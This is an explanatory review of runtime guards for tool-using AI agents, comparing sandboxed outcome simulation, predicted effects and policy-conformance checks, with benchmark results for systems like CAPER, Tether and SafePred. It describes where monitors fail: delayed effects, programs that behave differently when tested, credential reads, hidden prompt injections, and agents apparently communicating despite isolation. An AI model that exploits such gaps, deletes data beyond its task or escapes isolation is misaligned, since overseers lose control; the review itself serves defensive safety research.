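# Guards on autonomous actions: simulating outcomes versus checking specifications

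## What does each kind of check look at?

An autonomous agent is a program that works towards a goal by choosing its own steps. In most current agents, a large language model chooses them. A person types a request, the model picks a step, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next step. The model acts through tools, which are functions it can call. One tool might run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), another might cancel a flight, and another might refund a customer. Unlike a bad chat reply, which the reader can ignore, a bad tool call may have deleted files or moved money by the time anyone sees it.

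Developers therefore add a guard, which is any check that can stop an action before its effects become permanent. A guard may be a list of forbidden commands, a second language model, a proof checker or a person who approves each action. Most guards use one of two methods or a mix of both. Outcome simulation estimates what the action would do and judges that result. Specification conformance compares the action with a declared statement of what the agent may do. The two methods need different information and fail in different situations.

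### States, actions and the moment of commit

The state, $s$, is everything an action could read or change, such as the files in a project folder, the rows of a booking database, or an account balance. An action, $a$, is one tool call together with its arguments, so a $40 refund and a $400 refund are different actions. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) treats the agent as a function that maps the user's instruction and the current state to the next action. Running the agent produces a chain of states linked by actions. In that paper, however, the state is the agent's internal picture, assembled from what the tools report, and it can be wrong. It is better for a guard to consult the real database. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models the state of the tools themselves. A tool call takes their current state and returns an output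 and a new state. We write $T(s,a)$ for the state that actually follows from doing $a$ in $s$, leaving out the output. The trace, or history, $h$, is the recorded sequence of actions and results so far.

An action commits when its effects become permanent or visible outside. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sets this point where automatic rollback, which restores the state from before the action ran, ends. An edit to a file commits when it moves from a scratch copy to the real folder, and a message commits when it is sent. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) can count an action as committed later than *Cordon* does. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. The flight hold is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and the email can't be unsent. The Atomix software lets the bookings go through immediately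 but treats them as uncommitted until the whole trip settles, and it holds the email back. Under the *Cordon* definition, the hotel booking commits as soon as it reaches the hotel. This stricter definition is safer for a guard because the hotel knows about the booking by then.

### The two checks in notation

Let $T'(s,a)$ be an estimate of the next state. A simulation guard follows the rule

$$\text{admit } a \text{ in } s \iff \mathrm{OK}\big(T'(s,a)\big)$$

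and a conformance guard follows the rule

$$\text{admit } a \text{ in } s \iff (h,s,a)\models S$$

where $S$ is the specification and the sign $\models$ means "satisfies". No estimate of the next state occurs in the second formula. A conformance guard can work without knowing what the action will do, and relies on the author of $S$ having known.

In the first formula, OK needs a criterion that the simulation doesn't supply. A simulation produces a list of changes, such as fourteen deleted files and one opened network connection, without marking which are welcome. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPER, a system that runs an agent's shell commands in a sandbox before approving them. The paper points out that deleting the same files can be the task in one case and the damage in another. CAPER uses a second language model to compare the effects with the user's request.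 A fixed rule would also work, such as "Nothing outside the build folder may disappear", and would make OK a small specification of acceptable results. Both kinds of guard can therefore use rules, but a simulation guard checks an action's effects, while a conformance guard checks its form, meaning the tool, the arguments, the circumstances and what came before.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives a fully worked-out $S$. It expresses customer-service policies in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Its guard admits a call when at least one permit covers it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and the evaluation runs without error. The guard takes as input the call, facts from the live database and the record of earlier events. The formula separates whether a call is well-formed from whether the policy permits it,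 since a request to cancel a booking can have every field correctly filled in and still break the rules. The proof shows only that the guard's decisions match the written policy, so the guard will admit a harmful call if the policy permits it.

What happens when a guard hits an error is a design choice. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, built simpler gates, each a small function of the tool name, the arguments and the database state. If a gate crashes, the call proceeds, so that a bug in the gate doesn't stop legitimate work. Many guards also have a third option besides allowing or blocking a call, which is to ask a person. *Agentao* (2026), for example, defines a permission decision with the outcomes allow, prompt and deny. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks for a transfer of $100 to Bob, and the agent has to pause and ask unless the recipient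 is a verified family member. The person who is asked then has to look at either the likely effects or the form of the request, like any other guard.

### One command in two workspaces, and a refund

The CAPER paper opens with an example that shows the weakness of judging a command by its form. A user asks a coding agent to remove the build artifacts, which are files that a compiler can regenerate, and to recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. The program `make` looks up `clean` in a local file called the Makefile and runs the commands listed under it. In one workspace, those commands delete the folder `build/`, as is conventional. In the other, they delete `src/`, which holds the source code, and `.git/`, which holds the project history normally used to restore it.

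A guard that reads only the command gets the same input both times, so it must allow both or block both. A simulation guard gets two different next states, one without `build/` and one without `src/`, and can easily judge them against the user's request.

The second formula allows more sophisticated specifications, such as a rule that refers to the Makefile's contents, since the state includes the Makefile. But that rule would have to determine what an arbitrary script does, which no general procedure can do for every script, and the script may call a compiled program whose source isn't in the folder. Banning `make` outright is easy, but it would also block it in the harmless workspace.

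A simulation can miss a fault in a refund that a rule would catch. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses an artificial customer-support desk with a written procedure. The agent must identify the customer, find the order and the policy that covers the item, and check that a refund is allowed before paying out only the authorised sum. Mohammadi took correct runs and removed the eligibility check. The refund tool still carries out the call, as a real payment service would. If the item is refundable at full price, the customer gets the right sum and the same reply, word for word. A simulation guard that compared balances before and after would therefore find the same changes as in a proper refund. A rule that requires an eligibility check before any refund catches the fault, and Mohammadi's rule checker flagged all 50 runs that had it. The same applies to a missing manager's sign-off or customer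 consent, because a missing approval doesn't change the balances.

The objection is to skipping the check as a practice, because an agent that does so will eventually refund someone who isn't entitled to a refund. This particular refund arguably harmed nobody, since the customer was entitled to it.

Chen and colleagues state a general principle that fits both cases. Any guard has access to only part of the execution history, so it cannot reliably distinguish a history that breaks the rules from one that follows them if the two look the same in that part. For `make clean`, the visible part was the command text, and for the refund, it was the resulting balances. Making such a guard stricter stops more of both kinds of history without helping it tell them apart.

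### Two ways to be wrong

| | Guard admits the action | Guard stops the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful action** | missed harm | correct block |
| **Harmless action** | correct admission | false block |

A text-only guard that allows `make clean` produces a missed harm in the workspace with the bad Makefile. If it blocks the command, it produces a false block in the other workspace. Neither the missed-harm rate nor the false-block rate is very informative alone. In Mohammadi's experiments, a small language model told to check every step of finished runs flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 of the clean ones.

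Researchers also count different things as harm. Wu and colleagues count tasks that end in damage. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, count test episodes in which at least one call that violates the policy executes before any block. They separately count harmless episodes with at least one blocked call. An action can violate a policy and do no damage, as the refund did, or comply with the policy and do damage that its writers didn't foresee. Missed-harm rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare without knowing what each study counted.

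### Observed effects and predicted effects

The estimate $T'(s,a)$ can come from observed or predicted effects. Observed effects are the changes a system records when it runs the action in an isolated copy of the environment. Predicted effects come from a model, without running the action. A model that takes a current state and an action and returns the next state is called a world model, and a general-purpose language model can serve as one. In an earlier system called ToolEmu, a language model simulates the tool call. Wu and colleagues object that this yields the model's prediction of what the call does, which may differ from what the invoked code does. For example, a model given only the command `make clean` will probably predict the conventional effect of "clean", and will be wrong in a workspace where the command does something else. A model that is also given the Makefile has a much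 better chance of predicting the effect correctly.

Observation also has gaps. It covers only one run, and a program that depends on the time, chance or its surroundings may behave differently on the next. It also covers only effects that stay inside the copy. Rollback can't recall a request that has reached an outside server, so CAPER disables the network during the trial. The guard then has a record of the attempted connection, but not of how the server would have responded.

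### Rules on a call, on the state and on the history

Specifications differ in how much of $(h,s,a)$ they refer to. The simplest concern only a single call. For example, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) prohibited refunds above $500 in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They work for the company that makes the system they tested. To enforce this limit, the guard needs only the call's arguments. A rule that names forbidden tools is simpler still, but limited. In the dataset that Shang and colleagues built, every violating test case uses a tool that the policy permits, so a ban on particular tools would catch none of them.

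A guard must read the records to check a rule about the state. Kamath and colleagues use a retail benchmark's policy that a refund must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. In one test, a customer asks for a refund to a PayPal account. The call contains a valid order number and a valid account, but only the order record shows that the customer paid by credit card.

Rules on history concern what has or hasn't happened earlier. The same retail policy requires the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. In another test, the agent looked up an order straight away and gave its details to someone it had not identified. The lookup was an ordinary call, but the agent had skipped the identification that should have come first. Sankar and colleagues write such rules with three operators over the past. One requires that a condition held at the preceding relevant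 event, another that a matching event occurred at some earlier time, and the third that a condition has held continuously since some event. Each can apply to a particular order or customer, so that reading one order does not permit a change to another. Catching the refund without approval also takes a rule on history, because a $500 limit would let an unapproved refund of $40 through.

The border between state and history depends partly on what the system records as state. Reddy and colleagues' four gates formally take no history as input, but one of them blocks any write to a record that the agent has not read in the current session, so some log of the session must count as state. Similarly, a designer can turn a rule on history into a rule on state by storing approvals in the database. A simulation guard that inspects the database could then detect a missing approval too, if its criterion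 covers approvals.

### The older contrast in program analysis

Software engineers have for decades drawn a similar contrast between dynamic analysis, which runs a program and records what happens, and static analysis, which examines the program's text and reasons about all its possible runs. Ernst (2003) writes in *Static and dynamic analysis* that dynamic analysis gives exact facts about the runs that were tried, but no assurance about the others. Static analysis gives facts that hold for every run, but they are approximate and often weaker than one would like. For a function that returns the absolute value of a number, for example, it may establish only that the result is never negative. Ernst also argues that the two methods are more alike than they look, since each considers some subset of the possible runs directly and generalises from it.

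Simulating an action and observing its effects is dynamic analysis of a single run. Such analysis can miss what happens in other runs, but this matters less for a guard, which only has to be right about one run in one state. When CAPER approves a command, it keeps the state the trial produced instead of running the command again, so for local files the run it checked is the one that takes effect. If a guard discards the copy and repeats the action for real, the second run may differ from the one it checked.

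Conformance fits static analysis more loosely. Like static analysis, it doesn't execute the action, but it evaluates its rules on actual arguments and a live database. In Ernst's scheme, that makes it resemble an assertion, a line of code that tests a condition while the program runs. The approximation happens earlier, when whoever writes the rules has to specify which calls will be safe in states nobody has seen yet.

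## What does running an action in a disposable copy reveal?

A guard that first runs an action in a disposable copy doesn't need anyone to foresee what the action will do. CAPER, the system behind the `make clean` example, does this for every shell command a coding agent proposes. Wu and colleagues built it partly because asking a person about each command works badly. They cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. The approval rate would also be high if nearly all the commands were harmless, but frequent prompts do tire people.

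### From snapshot to commit

The agent works inside a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own file system. CAPER disables the container's network access and limits its memory and number of processes. When the agent proposes a command, CAPER saves a snapshot of the container and runs the command under `strace`, a Linux tool that logs system calls. System calls are the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file, starts another program or contacts a server. A time limit stops commands that hang. The command runs in the original container, not the snapshot, but this makes no difference because CAPER can discard either one. CAPER withholds the command's output until it has decided whether to allow the command, because the output can disclose a secret.

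A single command can generate tens of kilobytes of log, mostly about loading libraries and looking up settings. CAPER condenses the log into a short effects report, with a target of 4 kilobytes and a limit of 8. The report lists lasting changes to files, attempts to connect to a network, and printed output. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. For output and connections, it also lists the files that the same process read beforehand, since the process may have printed or sent their contents. The report includes any successful read of a password file or private key, even if nothing else happened. When space runs out, CAPER drops detail but keeps a count of what it dropped.

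In one recorded case, the agent ran `scripts/check-deps.py`, a script included in the project whose name suggests a routine dependency check. No file changed, so comparing the workspace before and after would have found nothing. But the log recorded a read of `.env`, where projects commonly keep credentials, followed by some output and repeated failed attempts to connect to the outside. CAPER reduced 165 KB of log to a 3.4 KB report and blocked the command.

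An approver, a language model separate from the agent, reads the user's request, the conversation so far, the command and the effects report, then answers "allow" or "block" with a short reason. It is instructed to check whether the effects stay within the request, whether the command touched credentials or security controls, and whether it set up anything to happen later. It is also instructed to treat any text from files or output as evidence and never as instructions. If the approver allows the command, CAPER discards the snapshot, keeps the new state and releases the output to the agent. If it blocks the command, CAPER deletes the container, starts a fresh one from the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can try another way.

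Using a disposable copy worked well in a test where the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, which also dropped three tables. The effects report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command as data loss without a backup. The agent then copied the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact. The result was partly luck, because the command had also compacted the database. Otherwise the report would probably have shown a changed file of the same size.

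### How much harm did it prevent?

Wu and colleagues ran CAPER on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). One of them, *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), evaluates what an agent does in a realistic software project. Some tasks hide malicious instructions in a file or a tool's output. Others offer a safe and a risky way to meet a reasonable request, such as a targeted database change and a complete reset. In the rest, something in the workspace, such as a note in a README file, shows that carrying out the request as worded would be dangerous. CAPER's tests used the 682 of SABER's 716 tasks that need only a shell.

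Without any approval, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm. The rate ranged from 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems: a rule-based checker, three guardrail models that classify text as safe or unsafe, Claude Code's built-in Auto Mode, and YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes for review. With CAPER, the rate was 6.7% (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 9.1%), well below the 14.8% (12.2% to 18.0%) for Auto Mode, the best of the six.

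SABER's scoring combines patterns of forbidden commands, checks on the changed state, and a language model as judge. Wu and colleagues found that it sometimes counted harmless acts as harm, such as writing a script without running it, and they corrected the rules for all systems. Their own system, CAPER, was being tested on the benchmark, so the change deserves scrutiny, but CAPER also had the lowest harm rate under the original scoring, at 9.0% against 16.0% for Auto Mode. Hu and colleagues report much higher harm rates in their own tests, 54.7% for the best of 13 models, but they leave out runs in which the model was incapable of the task, so those rates aren't comparable with CAPER's.

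CAPER's advantage over Auto Mode depended on the type of task. In tasks about tampering with code, 2.6% ended in harm with CAPER, compared with 17.5% with Auto Mode. In tasks about destroying data, CAPER did no better, at 14.3% compared with 13.0%. Perhaps this is because a record of deleted rows doesn't show whether the user wanted them deleted.

The agent also safely completed fewer SABER tasks under CAPER, 48.6% compared with 57.4% without approval. The share of tasks it declined or paused before doing harm rose from 9.1% to 19.1%. CAPER blocked nearly a quarter of all commands and at least one command in 78.8% of the tasks. Since every SABER task contains a hazard, these numbers can't show how many of the blocks were unnecessary.

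Wu and colleagues built a second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, by extending a small set of test projects that came with YoloFS. In each dangerous task, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does what the user wants but also deletes or overwrites a file the request doesn't mention. The tool may be a readable script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program without its source. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks has a harmless twin with the same request and command, and only the code inside the tool differs. An ordinary program scores the outcome by checking the final files. Because the twin's tool is harmless, any block of it is a false block.

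CAPER blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and the matching command in one of the 102 harmless twins (1.0%). Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and in the remaining ones the agent presumably never ran the harmful tool. The harm rate was 71.6% without approval and between 35.3% and 94.1% with the existing systems. TS-Guard, one of the guardrail models, blocked 38.9% of all commands but stopped the harmful one in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks, the same rate as for the harmless twins. Harm occurred in 94.1% of the dangerous tasks with TS-Guard, more than without approval, possibly because its blocks kept the agent from inspecting the tool before running it.

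The fairest comparison may be the one inside Claude Code, where the researchers replaced the built-in classifier with CAPER and kept everything else the same, including the agent and the approver's model. The harm rate on SABER was 14.8% with the classifier and 10.0% with CAPER. On YoloFS-Ext, it was 62.7% with the classifier and 6.9% with CAPER. The gain on YoloFS-Ext is much larger partly because CAPER's developers built the benchmark and all of its harms are damage to local files, which a before-and-after comparison is well suited to catch. The SABER result is probably a better guide to mixed work.

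### Evidence and judgment

The most informative experiment varied what the approver could read, using the same 102 pairs of tasks.

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Dialogue and observed effects (CAPER) | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The same, without the changed lines | 13.7% | 2.9% |
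| Weaker model, dialogue only | 25.5% | 53.9% |
| Weaker model, dialogue and observed effects | 33.3% | 4.9% |

To make the predictions, a language model read the command and the files it refers to, following references up to three levels deep, and described what it expected to happen. Harm then fell to 3.9%, below the rate with observed effects, although the difference is only four tasks and could be chance. The approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. It blocked every twin whose tool was a compiled program, which the predicting model couldn't read. It also blocked 46.2% of the twins whose tool was a plain script, which the model could read. With observed effects, it blocked none of these script twins. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to predictions leaving the approver uncertain. This result also matters for guards built on world models, which would rely on predictions alone.

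Showing the weaker model the observed effects of commands cut its false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9% of harmless commands, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. A likely explanation is that, without evidence, the model blocked commands that looked suspicious, and so stopped many harmful ones without identifying the harm. The report of effects would have removed that reason to block, and the model often failed to recognise the damage in the report. The increase in harm amounts to eight tasks, with one run per task, so its size is uncertain, but there is no sign that the evidence reduced harm for this model.

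Running a command in a disposable copy shows what it did, which clears harmless commands that look suspicious. A judge still has to decide whether the change was acceptable, and the quality of that decision depends on the judge and on how much the report contains. When the report left out the changed lines, harm in the tasks where the tool overwrote a file rose from 3 cases to 10, while harm in the deletion tasks hardly changed. A missing file is obvious from a list of changes, but an overwritten one appears only as a file with a new size.

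More context didn't always help either. When the approver received the command and the observed effects but neither the request nor the dialogue, only 1.0% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm and it blocked no twins, both better results than the full system's. No request in YoloFS-Ext asks for the harmful change, so an approver can safely treat the loss of a source file or a document as damage, and the dialogue may only make that loss seem justified. An approver that ignored the request would presumably do badly when a user wanted source files deleted.

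### Who should judge the effects?

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) present YoloFS, which stages every change so that the real files stay as they were until the user commits the session. After each command, the agent receives a summary of what changed and can return to an earlier snapshot. In their own test, a Claude agent faced 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects and undid the damage in 8. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the task. For example, one deployment script copied the source folder to a staging area and then deleted the original, and the agent noted the deletion but regarded it as normal for a deployment.

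With YoloFS, 35.3% of the 102 dangerous tasks in YoloFS-Ext ended in harm. The agent reverted a change in 66 runs, and 3 of those ended in harm. Of the 36 runs without a revert, 33 ended in harm. The undo mechanism evidently works, and most of the failures come from the agent deciding not to use it.

Wu and colleagues conclude that something outside the agent should judge the changes before they are committed. That seems sensible, since an agent that has just chosen a command has some reason to read the result as intended. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using an outside judge. With YoloFS, the agent's own model judged the changes, while CAPER used a different model as approver, and the weaker approver's results show how much the choice of model matters.

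The test also put YoloFS at a disadvantage in two ways. First, Zhong and colleagues intend a person to review the staged changes before they become permanent, but the 35.3% measures the state before that review. Second, YoloFS can ask the user before an agent reads a sensitive file, because a leak cannot be undone, but the version in CAPER's tests blocked nothing. On SABER, that version ended in slightly more harm than no approval at all (21.2% against 19.7%). Wu and colleagues attribute this to credentials that had already leaked, which the permission prompt is meant to prevent, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

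Written rules can also judge observed effects. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable layer on top of the file system, traces its system calls, and translates them into a few basic actions such as "copy" and "upload". A policy written in the Lean 4 language then decides whether to allow the command. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but denies the second, because copying the inventory also transferred its "sensitive" label to the report file.

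In a replay of recorded agent runs, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless ones. On the same runs, Auto Mode caught 91.6% of the harmful ones and stopped 9.7% of the harmless ones. Tether's perfect score covers only runs in which it could trace and interpret every action, which leaves out background processes and database queries. Sistla and colleagues also refined their policy by trying drafts on the benchmark's own runs, so Tether might make more errors on new tasks.

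Rules about observed effects can also fail, by being too strict or too lenient. When an agent searches a whole project for a word, the search program opens every file, including secret ones, so Tether has to treat the secrets as read and block what follows. The rules miss a harmful edit to a file that the agent may change, because the edit breaks no rule about data flow. A language model that reads the changed lines might catch it, so the two kinds of judge fail in different cases.

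### When dangerous commands are rare

Half of the tasks in YoloFS-Ext are dangerous. In ordinary use the share is surely much smaller, so a larger share of CAPER's blocks would be false. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 tasks are dangerous and that CAPER's rates carry over. It would block the harmful command in about 84 of the dangerous tasks and wrongly block about 99 (1%) of the 9,900 harmless ones, so more than half of its blocks would be false.

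In general, let $p$ be the share of dangerous tasks, $t$ the share of these that the guard blocks, and $f$ the share of harmless tasks that it blocks. The proportion of blocks that are correct is

$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}$$

With $p = 0.01$, $t = 0.843$ and $f = 0.01$, 46% of blocks would be correct. The estimate of $f$ comes from a single blocked twin, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 5.3%. As $f$ increases across that range, false blocks per 10,000 actions would rise from about 20 to 525, and the proportion of correct blocks would fall from 81% to 14%. An approver that sees only the dialogue, with $f$ at 61.8%, would produce over 6,000 false blocks. Sistla and colleagues also expect most of Tether's blocks to fall on harmless actions, because real attacks are rare.

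The 1% share of dangerous tasks is invented, and the twins aren't typical of everyday work. Each twin asks the agent to run a tool with unknown contents, which is more suspicious than listing a folder, so the false-block rate in ordinary use could be lower. It could also be higher, because the published rate counts only blocks of the command that runs the tool. CAPER blocked at least one command in about 107 of the 204 tasks in YoloFS-Ext, but the blocked harmful commands and the one blocked twin account for only 87 of these. In the other 20 or so, it blocked some other command, and the benchmark has no labels to show whether those blocks were correct.

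How much a false block matters depends on who has to deal with it. If a guard interrupts a person and is wrong half the time, that person will soon get used to clicking "approve". CAPER sends the reason for the block to the agent, which looks for another way to do the task, so a false block usually just adds extra steps.

The check takes time even when it blocks nothing. The median approval on SABER took 3.2 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the approver's model, and the same approver was no faster without an effects report. The snapshot, tracing and file comparison added about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. With about ten approvals per task, the total delay is roughly 40 seconds. Model fees were $0.019 per task, more than two thirds of which went to the approver.

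### What can't rollback restore?

CAPER's rollback restores files, but agents increasingly act on things other than files in their container. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, built a simpler snapshot system and recommends compensating actions for effects that have already reached an outside service. If an agent rents a cloud server and a later check fails, the guard has to tell the provider to shut it down. The guard therefore needs a known inverse for every call it permits, but some calls, such as sending an email, have none. Rollback also needs a way to judge whether a successful command did harm. Yan's prototype restores the snapshot only when a command fails, so the `make clean` that deletes the source code would succeed and its deletions would stay.

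Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. A backup can meet the first condition but cannot undo a disclosure.

Restoring a snapshot can also do damage. In experiments where someone else edited a file after the agent had changed it, restoring the old snapshot erased that person's work. A text merge preserved both when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and it left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. Such a collision is unlikely with CAPER because it decides within seconds. The risk grows when changes stay open for a whole session or when somebody rolls back the next day.

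Running programs also complicate rollback. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), files and the memory of running processes must be restored together, because otherwise a live program keeps data from files that no longer exist. CAPER restores only the files and starts a fresh container after a block, so a test server that the agent had launched earlier would presumably be gone. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

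CAPER avoids most outside effects by cutting off the network, but this also blocks much ordinary work, such as installing a package. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing access to package registries, because anything downloaded from them stays in the container and disappears on rollback. Tether instead holds each outgoing request at a local gateway, checks it against the policy, and then forwards or drops it. Once Tether forwards a request, that part of the command has committed, regardless of what the rest of the command does.

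Prevention matters because much of the damage is permanent. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the harms whose recoverability was clear from the reports, 40% could not be fully reversed.

### What can the trial miss?

A trial shows only what happens while the command runs. If a command installs a scheduled job or alters a script that will do damage next week, the trial may record little more than a changed file. CAPER's approver is instructed to look for such delayed behaviour, with mixed success. In the SABER tasks that involve leaving something persistent behind, 7.4% ended in harm under CAPER, compared with 20.4% without approval. When CAPER ran inside Claude Code, however, the rate was 18.5%, no better than the 16.7% under the built-in Auto Mode.

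CAPER checks only shell commands, so edits made with an agent's file-editing tool skip the trial. If such an edit plants harmful code, CAPER can first observe the effect when a later command runs that code. If the edit does harm by itself, such as by overwriting a configuration file, CAPER never checks it. People don't reliably catch the harm that CAPER misses. In the reports Zhong and colleagues collected where the timing was known, about one in ten users noticed the harm only later.

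A later run may also differ from the one that CAPER observed. A deployment script that passed today may run again on another date, with different data and network access. A program that stops when it can't connect never reaches its remaining code, and some programs act differently when they detect a test. Neither SABER nor YoloFS-Ext includes an attacker who adapts to the guard, so CAPER's rates don't cover such attackers.

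Finally, the method depends on the isolation holding. A trial run executes code that may be harmful, and Wu and colleagues assume that the container boundary and the snapshot mechanism work. Isolation can fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. If an effect escapes during a trial, it has already happened by the time the approver reads the report.

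## Can a model's prediction replace a trial run?

A coding agent can rehearse on a copy of its folder, but many actions can't be rehearsed because they affect systems that are hard to copy, such as a bank's payment service or a customer's inbox. *Gecko* (2026) simulates tool responses so that an agent can practise before it acts, because trial and error with real tools is costly and risky. A world model avoids this problem because it needs only a description of the situation. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, covers models that predict webpages, terminal output and even users' replies.

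Prediction might also catch harm that appears only after a trial has ended. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent setting up a Python project that changes the computer's system-wide Python version to make the code run. The code runs, so a trial would look successful. But package managers and other services depend on the old version, and the repair may involve reinstalling the system. In a similar scenario in *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026), an agent sets up graphics software that needs a particular driver and later plans to install a newer driver for another job. The installation would succeed, but the graphics software would stop working. A trial could reveal this only if somebody thought to rerun the earlier work afterwards.

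ToolEmu (2023), the early system in which a language model simulates tool calls, uses such predictions to test agents, not to guard them. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) uses ToolEmu to study whether agents know when to quit, and describes it as having 144 test cases that cover 36 sets of tools and nine types of risk. The emulator can also set up situations in which an agent is likely to fail. Testers can test a banking agent without building a banking system, but some of the failures they find may exist only in the emulation. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gives ToolEmu's false positive rate as 31.2%. A tester can review and discard a false alarm, but a guard with the same fault would stop legitimate work.

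### How SafePred turns a forecast into a decision

SafePred (February 2026) guards agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Before the task starts, a language model extracts policies from safety documents, merges duplicates and adds a general policy that actions must serve the user's goal. The agent then proposes one or more actions (the experiments used one). A language model acting as the world model receives each proposal with the screen contents, the task, the policies, the current plan and up to seven recent steps.

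The world model first predicts short-term effects, such as a dialog box opening. It then predicts long-term effects, such as whether the action will block a later step or make a change that nobody can undo. It describes these in general terms without simulating each step in between, because Chen and colleagues consider long chains of predicted screens unreliable. Finally, it lists the policies that the predicted effects would violate, and SafePred converts the list into a risk score $r$. If $\hat e$ stands for the predicted effects, $P$ for the policies and $\tau$ for a fixed threshold, the guard follows the rule

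$$\text{admit } a \text{ in } s \iff r(\hat e(s,a), P) \le \tau$$

SafePred is therefore a simulation guard that judges predicted outcomes against written rules. When the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a maximum number of attempts. In one recorded case, the agent was about to enter a placeholder password at an administrator prompt. The world model predicted that the password could end up in logs or scripts, and after receiving this feedback the agent stopped and waited for a person to type the password.

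The researchers tested SafePred with a GPT-4o agent on two benchmarks. OS-Harm contains malicious instructions and tasks in which the agent may cause harm by mistake. WASP contains only malicious instructions, which the agent encounters on websites. HarmonyGuard, the strongest baseline on WASP, checks actions against policies without predicting their effects.

| Guard | OS-Harm: complied with policy | OS-Harm: task completed | WASP: complied with policy | WASP: task completed |
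|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Policies in the agent's prompt | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred had the best result in every column, and it increased the number of completed tasks, which is unusual for a guard. But there is little evidence that it prevents delayed harm. Chen and colleagues class all the WASP attacks as short-term risks. They found 44 tasks with long-term risks in OS-Harm, and the agent complied with policy in 93.2% of these without any guard. SafePred raised this to 100%, a difference of three tasks. The general safety prompt also reached 100%, but the agent then completed hardly any of the tasks. When the researchers removed the long-term forecast from SafePred, compliance fell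 to about 93%, which suggests that the forecast helped, though this too is a difference of three tasks. They acknowledge that existing benchmarks represent delayed harm poorly.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from better judgement. When the guards only had to label the steps of recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. This difference of about one percentage point can hardly explain the 21-point difference in completed tasks, so the feedback and the revised plan probably account for much of the gain. OS-Harm runs with SafePred took about three times as long as runs without a guard and used almost twice as many tokens, the units of text that language models process.

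### A forecast that nobody reads

A guard can also predict without writing anything out. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, use a small neural network that condenses the run so far into a fixed-size set of numbers. When the agent proposes an action, the network computes the numbers it expects after that action and derives two scores from them, one for immediate harm and one for a run that is drifting towards harm. To train the second score, the researchers gave the harmful step $t^*$ a label of 1 and a limited number of earlier steps $t$ the label

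$$y_t = \exp\left(-\frac{t^*-t-1}{\rho}\right)$$

where $\rho$ determines how quickly the label fades with distance. The network thus learns to treat the steps shortly before the harm as warnings.

DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per check. On SafetyDrift, a benchmark of runs in which risk builds up gradually, it flagged 96.3% of the harmful runs and 3.7% of the harmless ones, but it had been trained on other runs from the same benchmark. On AgentDojo, which it had not trained on, it flagged 76.9% of the harmful runs and 29.4% of the harmless ones. Prediction made the guard more selective on a third benchmark, where false alarms rose from 9.8% to 25.4% when it scored the current state instead of the predicted one, while detection hardly changed. DreamGuard produces only scores, which don't explain to the agent or a person why an action was blocked.

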